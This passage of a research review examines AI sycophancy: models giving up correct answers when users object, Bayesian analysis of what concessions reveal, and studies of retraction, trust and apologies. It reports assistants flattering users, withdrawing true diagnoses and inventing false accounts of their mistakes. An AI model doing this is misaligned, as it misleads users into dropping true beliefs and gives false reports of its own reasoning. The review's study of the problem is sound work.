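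The argument is persuasive, but the phrase "the same update" could be misread. Equally strong evidence should shift the log-odds by the same amount, as in Gonçalves and colleagues' ball experiment, so the suspicious result is that the *rate of reversal* stayed the same. A model that treated the user as almost infallible could produce this result without sycophancy, although that much trust in an anonymous user who gives no reason would also be a serious error. The models also answered with one letter and no reasoning, so the result may not hold for a model that works through the question again.

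*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* argues that models revise their answers in response to whatever the conversation contains, and that sycophancy is the case where a user's bare assertion gets too much weight. The researchers tested two models from OpenAI (the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6) and two from Anthropic (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), and added a claim supporting a wrong answer to each question. Claims from an apparently credible source changed the models' answers far more than the user's own belief did. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers mostly switched to the source's.

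They also tested whether the models were seeking approval. They told some models that the user would see the answer, and others that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases. This is evidence against the idea that a model tailors its answer to its audience. Training that rewarded agreement could still explain the effect, because a habit learned in training may persist even when the user won't see the answer.

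Evidence from inside two small open models supports the same conclusion. Researchers identified 1,000 weights, among billions, that supported yielding to users, and set them to zero. The models then yielded less, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections from experts, reference works and tools. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with new examples. This suggests that the two behaviors rely on some, but not all, of the same weights.

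These findings suggest that preference training is probably not the only reason models give up correct answers. Pretraining seems to make models generally ready to use claims in the text they are given, and later training seems to teach them to back down when a user objects, to a degree that varies with the developer's methods. Most studies of training stages used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the companies behind the leading assistants don't publish the intermediate versions that researchers would need to settle the question for those assistants.

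### Scoring stubbornness as well as surrender

A model that never changes its mind gets a perfect score on the standard test. Opus 5, for example, had a low rate of yielding to users but was also reluctant to accept better-supported corrections. Instructions against sycophancy can have a similar effect. In the study of in-context updating, prompts that mentioned only the user made models less responsive to both users and reliable sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the four commercial models).

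*Room to Reconsider* gives a formula for the net effect of an objection on accuracy. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *k* the share of right answers the model abandons, and *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects, accuracy changes by (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*, so an objection helps when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). Qwen3-4B got 66% of questions right at first. When it had room for a full reply to "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers but corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. When its reply was limited to 96 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and the gain disappeared.

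Net accuracy isn't enough by itself, because it depends on how many first answers were wrong. Subtracting *k*, the share of right answers abandoned, from *c*, the share of wrong answers corrected, avoids this problem. A model that never changes its answers scores zero, and one that changes them indiscriminately scores zero or less. By this measure, Qwen3-4B scores 30 points with full replies and 4 with short ones. A change that makes a model hold on to its right answers can still lower its score. In a version of the test without any reasoning, the researchers altered the model's internal state until it stopped abandoning right answers. That rate fell from 6.1% to zero, but corrections fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, so the score dropped from 8 points to under 2.

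A count of reversals also doesn't distinguish a model that corrects its errors from one that abandons right answers. On Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems, an objection often led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write out the calculation again, and at least 85% of those replies ended with the right answer. It was far more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing any work, and when the user stated an opposite opinion, it was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one.

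A fairer test would vary both the first answer and the quality of the objection. For the server outage, it might include these cases.

| First diagnosis | What the user sends | Good response | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | "That can't be right" | Checks again and keeps the diagnosis | Surrender |
| Right | A different cause, with no reason | Compares the two and keeps the diagnosis | Surrender |
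| Right | A credible report that happens to be mistaken | Lowers its confidence and says what would settle the matter | Ignoring the report |
| Wrong | "That can't be right" | Checks again and corrects itself if it can | Repeating the error without checking |
| Wrong | The log entry that shows the real cause | Retracts the diagnosis | Stubbornness |

The third row follows from the in-context updating paper's point that whether a revision is justified depends on the support available at the time, not on whether it turns out to be correct. The fourth row deserves a lighter penalty than the fifth because the model may not know the answer, as with Tran's persistent errors.

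Each case also needs a control without the objection, and the model must be able to reason before it answers. Small changes to the prompt can distort the result. When Gupta and colleagues moved an instruction to be concise from the objection to the original question, the share of correct answers that Llama-3.1-8B abandoned fell from 54.7% to 42.8%.

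## How does a sycophantic concession mislead differently from an honest retraction?

A sycophantic concession misleads users when they believe it and give up a true claim, whereas an honest retraction usually fails because people go on believing part of a false one. The wording can be the same in both cases. How strongly a concession indicates an error depends on how often the assistant backs down from correct answers, and experiments suggest that users seldom work this out without help. Those experiments tested people with unreliable or overly agreeable AI systems, but none measured the effect of an assistant wrongly withdrawing its own correct answer.

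### The same apology from two assistants

Suppose two companies use different assistants to diagnose server outages. Each assistant makes 1,000 diagnoses, and an engineer replies "That can't be right" to every one. Both assistants are right 90% of the time and back down on 80% of their wrong diagnoses. One is careful and backs down on 2% of its right diagnoses, while the other is compliant and backs down on 60%. These rates are invented, but they are close to the extremes that researchers measured in 2026.

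| | Careful assistant | Compliant assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses withdrawn (of 100) | 80 | 80 |
| Right diagnoses withdrawn (of 900) | 18 | 540 |
| Chance that a withdrawn diagnosis was wrong | 82% | 13% |
| Chance that a defended diagnosis was wrong | 2% | 5% |

Both engineers read "You're right, I apologize. The certificate was not the cause." The certificate probably wasn't the cause at the company with the careful assistant, but it probably was at the other company, and the engineer there should hardly change their mind.

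As before, *a* is the share of answers that are right, *c* is the share of wrong answers that the assistant gives up, and *k* is the share of right answers that it gives up. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a conceded answer was wrong is (1 − *a*)*c* / [(1 − *a*)*c* + *ak*]. A concession therefore multiplies the odds that the answer was wrong by *c*/*k*, which is 40 for the careful assistant and 1.33 for the compliant one.

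Even a slightly compliant assistant can make misleading concessions. If it is right 90% of the time and concedes 80% of its errors, most of its concessions will be mistaken if it also gives up more than about 9% of its right answers. On harder questions, if both assistants were right only half the time, even the compliant one's concessions would point to a real error 57% of the time. The table also assumes that engineers object to right and wrong diagnoses equally often. If they objected 1.5 times as often to wrong ones, the figures in the third row would rise to 87% and 18%.

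Making a model concede less often doesn't necessarily make its concessions more informative, because halving both *c* and *k* leaves the ratio *c*/*k* unchanged. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with two kinds of follow-up. When a user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?", the models abandoned between 17% and 74% of their right answers on average. When they instead received a reference note with relevant evidence, they corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers.

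The researchers then trained the models to hold on to right answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, the share of right answers that Llama-3.1-8B abandoned fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the share of errors it corrected after the reference note also fell, by 53.7 points. Training for both goals at once helped, although every model still showed the trade-off on at least one of the four question sets. These figures can't be used directly in the formula, because *c* and *k* should describe the same kind of objection.

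### Two kinds of harm

When the careful assistant withdraws a false diagnosis, the main danger is that the engineer leaves the certificate recommendation in the report. Now suppose the certificate had expired, the engineer responsible for renewing it blamed a power cut, and the compliant assistant withdrew its true diagnosis. The engineer would delete a recommendation that the company needed, and would believe in the power cut more firmly than before because a knowledgeable adviser seemed to have checked the matter and agreed.

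The compliant assistant backs down on 60% of its correct diagnoses, so its agreement is little evidence that the engineer was right. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models how such agreement affects a perfectly rational person. In the model, a user states a hypothesis, and a chatbot responds with an example chosen to fit it. The user then updates their beliefs as if the example were a fair sample of the world. Averaged over many users, belief in each hypothesis does not change, so the group learns nothing. But each user who keeps receiving examples that fit the same hypothesis grows more certain of it.

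In one experiment, 557 people had three rounds to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people often guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". Of those who used an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, and confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points out of 100. When the chatbot showed random even numbers regardless of the guess, 29.5% found it, and confidence fell by 56.8 points. More people in the random group dropped out before giving a final rating, which may have affected the confidence figures. The puzzle had no stakes and involved no retractions, but the experiment shows that a chatbot can strengthen a mistaken belief by supplying examples that fit it, even when the examples are genuine.

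Sycophantic concessions also make later retractions less credible. An engineer who learns how readily the compliant assistant gives way should largely ignore its concessions, and would then miss the 80 in every 1,000 diagnoses that it was right to withdraw. Even an engineer who thinks they are equally likely to have the careful or the compliant assistant should put the chance that a withdrawn diagnosis was wrong at only 22%, so the careful assistant's honest retractions become much less convincing too.

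A simulation shows the same harm over longer conversations. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) modeled rational users who began undecided on a yes-or-no question and talked to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round, the user stated an opinion, and the chatbot either reported a randomly chosen fact or said whatever best supported that opinion, true or not. With a fully sycophantic chatbot, half of the users who didn't suspect it became at least 99% sure of the false answer at some point. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot.

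Simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic were misled far less often. But when 10% to 50% of its replies were sycophantic, it still misled them more than an impartial chatbot did. Above 50%, they tended to notice the pattern and discount the replies, so they learned little about the truth. Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to mention. The simulated users were ideal reasoners, unlike real people, and the simulation's settings were arbitrary, but the results suggest that warning users about sycophancy won't fully solve the problem.

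### Does continued influence protect the user?

If withdrawn claims keep influencing people, a user might still half believe a correct answer that the assistant wrongly withdrew. To check this with the same invented case, suppose each engineer starts out 90% sure of the diagnosis and treats any concession as if it came from the careful assistant. In the last column, the concession has half its effect in log-odds, which is roughly the shortfall in the ball experiment by Gonçalves and colleagues.

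| | Belief in the diagnosis that the concession justifies | Belief if the concession has its full effect | Belief if it has half its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful assistant | 18% | 18% | 59% |
| Compliant assistant | 87% | 18% | 59% |

Continued influence helps the compliant assistant's user, but only by accident: their belief ends 28 points too low instead of 69. The same resistance to retraction leaves the careful assistant's user 41 points too high, so continued influence can't replace judgment about which concessions to believe.

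The protection may also be weaker than the table suggests. A sycophantic concession often adopts the user's theory as an alternative explanation, which is the most reliable way to weaken belief in a withdrawn claim. The user who objected probably doubted the answer to begin with, so there may be little belief to linger.

Nobody seems to have measured whether a true claim keeps influencing people after it is wrongly withdrawn. The usual experiments, as Hey and colleagues describe them, use invented news reports, where the withdrawn claim is false only because the story says so. The mechanisms psychologists propose therefore don't obviously depend on whether a claim is really true, which is a reason to expect some continued influence from wrongly withdrawn truths. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* notes that fact-checking research has concentrated on false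 claims, with comparatively little work on true ones.

The nearest evidence comes from DeVerna and colleagues, whose AI fact-checker mislabeled some true headlines as false. People who saw those verdicts believed the headlines less, so a mistaken verdict can weaken a true belief. But the AI was judging someone else's claims rather than withdrawing its own. A direct test would have an assistant give one group a correct answer and then withdraw it, give a second group only the answer, and give a third group no answer, then compare the groups' later decisions.

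### A wrong answer withdrawn for no good reason

A concession can be sycophantic even when the original answer was wrong. Suppose a disk failure caused an outage, the assistant blamed a certificate, and the engineer wrote only "That can't be right." The assistant replies, "You're right. I misread the renewal date in your records. A power cut caused the outage." It had never seen any records, and nothing in the conversation suggested a power cut.

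The engineer is better off for having dropped a false diagnosis, but the reply adds a false cause and a false account of how the mistake happened. The false cause may even make the retraction more effective, because it gives the engineer another explanation to replace the certificate. The engineer could then stop looking before anyone checks the disk.

A test that checks only whether the model withdrew a wrong answer would count this as a success, even though nothing the engineer wrote justified the withdrawal.

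Such cases may be common among apparent corrections. If a bare objection makes the compliant assistant withdraw its diagnosis 60% of the time, whether or not the diagnosis is right, then 60 of its 80 withdrawals of wrong diagnoses would have happened even if those diagnoses had been right. The same reasoning gives 2 of 80 for the careful assistant. An engineer who later finds the failed disk might still remember that the compliant assistant "admitted its mistake" and trust its next concession more.

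### What users notice

Users need some idea of *k* to discount concessions sensibly, and they can learn it only by finding out that an abandoned answer was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn an adviser's reliability with and without such feedback in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. In the conditions described below, the chatbot argued for the right answer in either all or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others didn't.

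| Fifth question | Correct answers shown? | Persuaded by an adviser that had always been right | Persuaded by an adviser that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student was unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student was unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student was confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student was confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students relied much less on the adviser that had misled them. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference, even in the last row. That row is the most worrying because these students had correct answers and were 95% confident in them on average, yet almost half abandoned them on the advice of an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row.

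In the second experiment, students without feedback rated the reliable adviser as wrong less often than the unreliable one (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but didn't rely on it more. Students with feedback in the first experiment recognized that the bad adviser was often wrong, yet thought honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely. Judging why an assistant has conceded could be just as hard. The chatbot in these experiments opposed its users in the decisive conversation, so it wasn't being sycophantic there, and it never withdrew a claim. But the need for feedback probably carries over to concessions and retractions. A sycophantic concession may make feedback rarer, because a user who has just heard "you're right" has less reason to keep checking.

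Users also miss sycophancy when it harms their work. In Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues' *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 students tried to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and one with a chatbot that corrected them. On average, they achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the endorsing one, a result not distinguishable from no improvement. Yet 71% noticed no difference between the chatbots, and the students rated them equally helpful and reliable.

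One student asked the endorsing chatbot about a mistaken idea, received irrelevant code and spent much of the session trying to make it run. Another rejected a correct explanation from the correcting chatbot and then rated that chatbot as less reliable. The study was small. The researchers also gave both chatbots information about the students' misconceptions, so the gap between ordinary assistants is probably narrower.

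An assistant can also repeat a user's errors when the two haven't openly disagreed. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, asked 60 people to rank items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, discuss the ranking with GPT-4o and submit a final version. People's first lists contained an average of 2.2 items that experts had left out of theirs. For each additional wrong item in a person's first list, the assistant's recommendations contained about 0.25 more wrong items on average. When more of a person's errors reappeared in the advice, the final ranking tended to be worse.

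GPT-4o always saw the user's list before ranking the items, so the study can't show how many of these errors it would have made anyway. Still, the association suggests why an assistant's agreement is poor confirmation, since some of it may just repeat the user's own view. Teaching people to leave their assumptions out of prompts and to ask for criticism didn't reduce the overall share of errors that reappeared, but it did make the assistant much less likely to put a wrong item at the same rank as the user had.

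The effect on confidence is less consistent. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two preregistered studies with 1,604 participants in which sycophantic responses about personal conflicts made people surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with a version told to put accuracy before agreement, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary version. But average changes in confidence didn't differ significantly between the four versions, and the overall test for falls in confidence narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests.

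In separate benchmark tests, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time after repeated challenges, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version. But participants found it less respectful and less satisfying. They may have been reacting to its tone, because the instructions changed both its tone and how readily it agreed. Either way, people can't reliably judge whether a concession is honest by how pleasant it feels.

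Trust doesn't help users separate good answers from bad ones either. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more did better when its first answer was right and worse when it was wrong.

The best evidence that sycophancy doesn't always do harm comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as dividing money or forecasting stock prices, and recorded which way each person leaned before some of them consulted an AI chatbot. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, but on average it moved people away from their leanings. This narrowed the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. The chatbot also slightly improved accuracy on tasks with a right answer. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82%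 had expected the gap to widen.

A more sycophantic version of the chatbot narrowed the gap less, but the useful information in its advice still outweighed the harm from sycophancy. The harm from a sycophantic concession is harder to offset this way, because the useful information was the original answer and the AI has told the user to disregard it.

### How to tell them apart

Users can seldom tell from a single concession why the assistant made it, so they have to look at what came before it and what happens when they ask again. A stated reason helps if it concerns the claim and the user can check it, as with "The certificate is valid until March." "I misread your records" does not meet these conditions, because a model can produce that sentence whether or not it is true. If an assistant always gives a reason, users learn something from it only by checking it.

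The user can also check whether anything new came up between the answer and the concession. A pasted log entry showing a failed disk is a good reason to drop the certificate diagnosis, even if the assistant tends to give in to users, but a repeated objection is not. A user's report of evidence falls in between. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, a user's statement that a lookup tool had returned an answer influenced most models nearly as much as the tool's own output did. An assistant that concedes after an engineer reports that the logs show a disk failure may be responding reasonably, but its agreement is not further evidence that the engineer read the logs correctly.

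The engineer can remove the pressure by pasting the same evidence into a new chat and asking what caused the outage, without mentioning the first diagnosis, the objection or a preferred explanation. If the model gives the certificate diagnosis again, pressure probably caused the concession.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this approach. In the study, two models received a verdict on a dispute from a copy of themselves that didn't know which party was the user. The models adopted the blind verdict in 85% and 79% of cases, which made their answers less sycophantic. In some of the remaining cases, they favored the user despite having the blind verdict and instructions not to take sides. They rarely consulted a blind copy without prompting, and when they did, they often left out necessary information.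 The user therefore has to set up the test.

Getting the same diagnosis in a new chat shows that the model's answer is stable, but not that it is correct. Tran's models repeated many of their wrong answers in new chats. Suppose a new chat repeats a right diagnosis 95% of the time and a wrong one 60%. After the compliant assistant concedes, a repeat would raise the chance that the original diagnosis was right from 87% to 91%. A different diagnosis would change it much more, lowering it to 46%, and the engineer would then need to look at the disk.

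Another useful test is to reverse the user's opinion. Naveed and Fain gave their four versions of GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 personal conflicts, each told once from each side. In 25% of the conflicts, the ordinary version told both sides that they were not in the wrong, and a version instructed to agree did so in 63%. An engineer could similarly open two new chats, blame the certificate in one and the disk in the other, and see whether the assistant agrees both times.

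An auditor can learn more by asking questions with known answers and running a control without the objection. Reading the model's reasoning trace, where that is possible, will reveal some sycophantic concessions but not all. The auditor should also check whether the model's stated reasons for conceding were true, which would catch cases like the imaginary renewal records.

Large differences in *k* take few questions to detect. If an auditor objects without evidence to 50 right answers, the careful assistant should give up about one of them and the compliant assistant about 30.

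## Does admitting an error cost trust, and do apologies help?

Admitting an error tends to lower trust in a source somewhat when people would not otherwise have heard of the error. When they already know of it, they usually trust a source that admits it more than one that denies it. Apologies can make an admission more welcome, but the main study of chatbot apologies measured which apologies people like, not whether they help people reason or decide. Much of the evidence comes from studies of news outlets, scientists and robots. Sen and Lee's experiment with the chatbot Drew is the closest test of an AI assistant that retracts its own claim.

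### What a retraction costs a news outlet

In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) showed 2,862 Americans an imitation Twitter feed in which the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) reported that a man had left Toronto to become an executioner for the Islamic State. The real CBC and the *New York Times* had published and later retracted stories based on this man's claims. Participants then saw a second feed with a retraction from the CBC, a critic's tweet asking why anyone had published such an unreliable source, both, or neither. They rated the claim and their trust in the CBC on four-point scales.

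| What the second feed contained | Change in accuracy of belief | Change in trust in the CBC |
|---|---|---|
| The CBC's retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| The critic's tweet | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| The retraction, then the critic's tweet | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| The critic's tweet, then the retraction | +0.57 | −0.14 |

The changes are relative to people who saw neither message. Of them, 63.3% thought the claim somewhat or very accurate, compared with 19.0% of those who saw only the retraction. The gain in accuracy was large (d = 0.91) and the loss of trust was small (d = 0.12). Trust fell most among people with the highest general trust in the media.

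Even so, an outlet that cared only about its trust rating would have no reason to retract. If nobody had noticed the error, staying silent would not lower its rating. If a critic had already spoken up, the rating would fall by 0.06 points if the outlet stayed silent and by 0.14 if it retracted. This comparison is a little unfair to retractions, because the CBC's tweet admitted that the reporting fell short while the critic only asked questions. A critic who had proved the error might have lowered trust more. For each point of accuracy gained, the retraction lowered trust by about 0.13 points and the critic's tweet by about 0.38.

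The experiment covered one story from an outlet that most Americans don't follow, and it measured trust in a single survey. It can't show whether an outlet that regularly corrects itself earns a better reputation over the years. Dan Gillmor, one of the researchers, argues in Nieman Lab that outlets should accept the short-term loss of trust anyway.

Some of the loss of trust may come from reminding people that news can be false. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* describes two experiments with 1,472 people in Chile. Political fact-checks reduced misperceptions, but people who read them trusted the news less than people who didn't, especially when the fact-check debunked a claim that suited their politics.

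### Scientists who say they were wrong

Experiments on scientists usually test something different, because every participant learns that the research is in doubt. *Common*, a University of Houston press release, describes five experiments by the psychologist Adam Fetterman and a colleague. In one, about 500 Americans read an invented article about a scientist whose finding another researcher had failed to replicate. Depending on the version, the scientist said the finding looked wrong, insisted that it was real or declined to comment. Readers rated the scientist who admitted the error as more expert, honest and benevolent than the other two. In a later experiment, readers rated the scientist more favorably for admitting the error, and less favorably for refusing to admit it, than when nobody had asked for a response.

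These results are compatible with the CBC's loss of trust. Freitag and colleagues compared a retraction with a feed that revealed no error, so their figure includes the harm done by the error itself. In the scientist experiments, that harm was the same in every group, and only the response differed. *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (Ebersole, Axt and Nosek, 2016) surveyed 4,786 American adults, as well as students and researchers. It similarly found that a scientist's reputation depended more on how they pursued knowledge and responded to replications than on whether their first result was true.

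Admitting an error can also affect perceived honesty and competence differently. Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021), in *No harm in being self-corrective*, describe an earlier experiment in which a science blogger who admitted an error seemed less expert but more honest and well-meaning. In their own first study, 337 people read an interview with an invented psychologist who either doubted one of his old studies or stood by it. Depending on the version, he also planned to adopt none, some or many of the reforms then under discussion in his field.

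Doubting the old study slightly improved ratings of his integrity and benevolence, but did not significantly change ratings of his expertise or the credibility of his future findings. His response to the planned reforms had a much larger effect. On a six-point scale, the credibility of his future work averaged about 2.9 when he rejected the reforms and 4.2 when he accepted some of them. The researchers excluded 184 of the 521 people who finished the study, including 105 who misreported what he had said, so the results describe attentive readers. They suggest that people care less about the admission than about what the source will do differently. This is a problem for an AI assistant, which may not do anything differently in its next conversation.

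### Who should correct the chatbot?

Sen and Lee's participants made small talk with Drew before and after it made its false health claim. Drew or the expert chatbot, Dr. Kerry, then gave a correction that involved much more than a retraction. The chatbot asked for the participant's reasoning, challenged it with evidence and invited the participant to reflect.

| Who made the correction | Average fall in belief (points on a seven-point scale) | Drew's trustworthiness (1 to 7) | Drew's expertise (1 to 7) |
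|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |
| Expert chatbot | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |

The drop in belief did not differ significantly between the groups, but they were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage for self-correction. Drew's ratings did differ significantly, by about 0.6 standard deviations.

Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction fixed the error without damaging Drew's credibility. The design supports a weaker conclusion, that Drew was rated more credible when it corrected the error itself than when someone else did. Participants apparently rated its credibility only in the final questionnaire, so there is no earlier rating to compare. The study also had no group in which the error went uncorrected. Trust may have fallen in all three groups and fallen least after self-correction. Some people in the self-correction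 group said their trust had not fully recovered.

The admission itself may not explain the difference either. Participants in the self-correction group rated Drew just after watching it argue carefully from evidence, while the others had last dealt with Dr. Kerry or a web page. Seeing that argument last could have raised Drew's expertise rating. A better comparison would have Drew end every session with an equally good explanation of something unrelated.

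The reported degrees of freedom (2 and 99) imply that the main analysis included only 102 of the 120 people the researchers recruited. Since the key p-values lay between .02 and .04, leaving out the other 18 could have changed whether the differences were significant. Each participant also had only one session with Drew and saw one error, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a chatbot has to correct itself repeatedly.

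Sen and Lee also report that rapport made self-correction more effective. In the self-correction group, people who had told Drew more about themselves changed their beliefs more (r = .38), while the correlation was close to zero in the other two groups. This evidence is weak, because the self-correction group's correlation was barely significantly different from the expert group's (p = .045) and, by the same test, not significantly different from the web-page group's (p ≈ .09). People who felt close to Drew may also have believed its false claim more strongly, which would have given them more room to change.

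### How much trust should survive an error?

One participant took Drew's self-correction as a sign that it "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". Drew had learned nothing, because the researchers had planned both the error and the correction. Retracting an error doesn't normally retrain an ordinary assistant either, so the next user who asks the same question may get the same false answer. Trust based on the belief that the assistant has learned from its error is therefore undeserved.

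Still, self-correction can be a good reason to trust an assistant more than one whose errors other people have to find. Suppose half of all assistants are reliable and give wrong answers 5% of the time, the other half are unreliable and give wrong answers 30% of the time, and an engineer doesn't know which kind the company has. Reliable assistants retract 80% of their errors unprompted, unreliable ones retract 40%, and a colleague finds the rest. Bayes' rule then gives the following.

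| What the engineer has seen | Chance that the assistant is unreliable | Chance that its next answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 18% |
| An error that the assistant retracted | 75% | 24% |
| An error that a colleague had to find | 95% | 29% |

The engineer should trust the assistant less after either error, but the loss should be smaller after a retraction. These figures are invented, and the pattern holds only if reliable assistants catch a larger share of their errors and unreliable ones make so many more errors that they still issue more retractions overall. Under these assumptions, Sen and Lee's participants were right to rate a self-correcting Drew above the others, though not necessarily as high as 5.59.

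Trust in AI may often start too high. Jones and colleagues found in experiments on advice that people relied heavily on AI advisers from the beginning and cut back only after evidence of inaccuracy. In one experiment, participants trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. A retraction that lowers trust may therefore bring it closer to the right level. Users also seldom recognize an unreliable adviser without outside feedback, so a retraction may be one of the few warnings they get.

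How far trust should fall also depends on what the user already knew. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of people's experiences with false AI answers, 49% of participants said their trust had not changed, 20% reported a slight fall and 31% a significant one. Some people in the last group hadn't known that language models make things up, so they had more to learn from a false answer. Someone who already checked every important answer could reasonably carry on as before. Participants also often trusted AI for some purposes and not others, which is sensible because a false diagnosis is a reason to doubt the assistant's other diagnoses but gives little reason to doubt its spelling.

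Average trust ratings are thus a poor way to judge a retraction. A more useful experiment would give people new advice after the retraction, some of it wrong, and measure whether they had become better at accepting the correct advice and rejecting the rest.

### The price of honesty

If users abandon assistants that admit errors and stay with those that never do, companies have a reason to build the second kind. Freitag and colleagues see this conflict in journalism, between the duty to inform readers and an outlet's interest in looking reliable. The conflict could be worse for AI, because developers train models partly on people's ratings of their replies. If raters give lower scores to replies that admit a mistake, training would favor replies that leave the mistake uncorrected. This risk is plausible, but none of the experiments described here tested it.

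The remedy is to judge the error and the admission separately. The engineer can blame the assistant for the false diagnosis and still credit it for the retraction, since the alternative was the same false diagnosis with no retraction. OpenAI applies this principle when it trains models to confess, because admitting a failure doesn't reduce the reward for the answer.

Admitting an error should restore some of the trust lost through the error, but it should never earn the assistant more trust than a right answer would have. Sen and Lee cite an experiment in which people found agents that corrected their own errors more capable and humanlike than agents that made no errors, and one of their participants said that a little misinformation made Drew "feel more real". If a corrected error earned more trust than a right answer, a company could profit from an assistant that made small mistakes and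 then withdrew them.

### Which apologies do people prefer?

A retraction doesn't have to include an apology, although chatbots often add one. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people three scripted conversations between a chatbot and a user called Alice. In one, the chatbot steered her toward nursing or teaching, apparently because she was a woman. In another, it cited a paper that didn't exist, and in the third, it gave the wrong time for a reservation. After each error, participants chose between two apologies.

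The rote apology was just "I'm sorry." The explanatory one added a cause, such as a mix-up over time zones, and the empathic one described the harm, such as the inconvenience to Alice. The chatbot then corrected the error in the same way in every version, for example by giving the right time.

Overall, and for the reservation, people preferred explanatory apologies to empathic ones and liked rote ones least. For the biased career advice, they preferred the empathic apology, and the explanatory one did no better than the rote one, partly because some people read its reference to biased training data as an excuse. For the invented paper, none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. Some people did choose the rote apology, and 61% of the reasons they gave concerned its brevity.

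The study measured participants' preferences, not their beliefs. Participants judged someone else's conversation and had no false belief to give up or decision to make. The repair was always correct, and Alice always accepted it with thanks. The apology people prefer may not be the most effective at correcting their beliefs, since Connor Desai and Reimers found no evidence that explaining the origin of an error makes a correction more effective.

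For example, in the explanatory version of the apology for the invented paper, the chatbot said it made mistakes because it generated answers from patterns in its training data without checking them. It then recommended another paper. The same explanation applied to that recommendation, which the chatbot gave no sign of having checked.

### Apologies that wear out

Most of the research on trust after repeated errors involves robots, so it should be applied to chatbots with caution. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises restore less trust in a robot's ability and integrity as its failures accumulate. A broken promise reduces trust more than a failure that followed a simpler repair. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes experiments in which none of these strategies fully restored trust after several failures, though the next failure may have come before trust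 had time to recover.

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people worked with robots on construction-style tasks. A robot's apology only partly repaired trust, and it improved people's view of the robot as a communicator more than their view of its competence. After as few as two errors, participants were less willing to give the robot more tasks. The more pessimistic participants wanted to see the robot correct its behavior and gave little weight to its expressions of regret.

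Studies disagree about where a robot should place the blame for an error. *WSM-Aware HRI* reports that accepting an internal fault works better than denial, while *When Robots Say No* describes a study in which blaming outside factors was the most effective explanation. If both results hold, an explanation can restore trust without being true. An assistant should give the real cause if it knows it, even when another explanation would restore more trust.

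Evidence of improvement seems to restore trust better than any wording. Sen and Lee cite a study in which showing people that an AI system had improved raised their trust above its starting level. An assistant usually can't offer such evidence, and "I'll be more careful next time" is a promise it may be unable to keep. But it can change how it works within the conversation. After a second false diagnosis, for instance, it can ask for the log before naming a third cause. The construction study recommends that robots switch to verifying their work or asking for human confirmation after repeated errors.

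### When an apology takes the place of the facts

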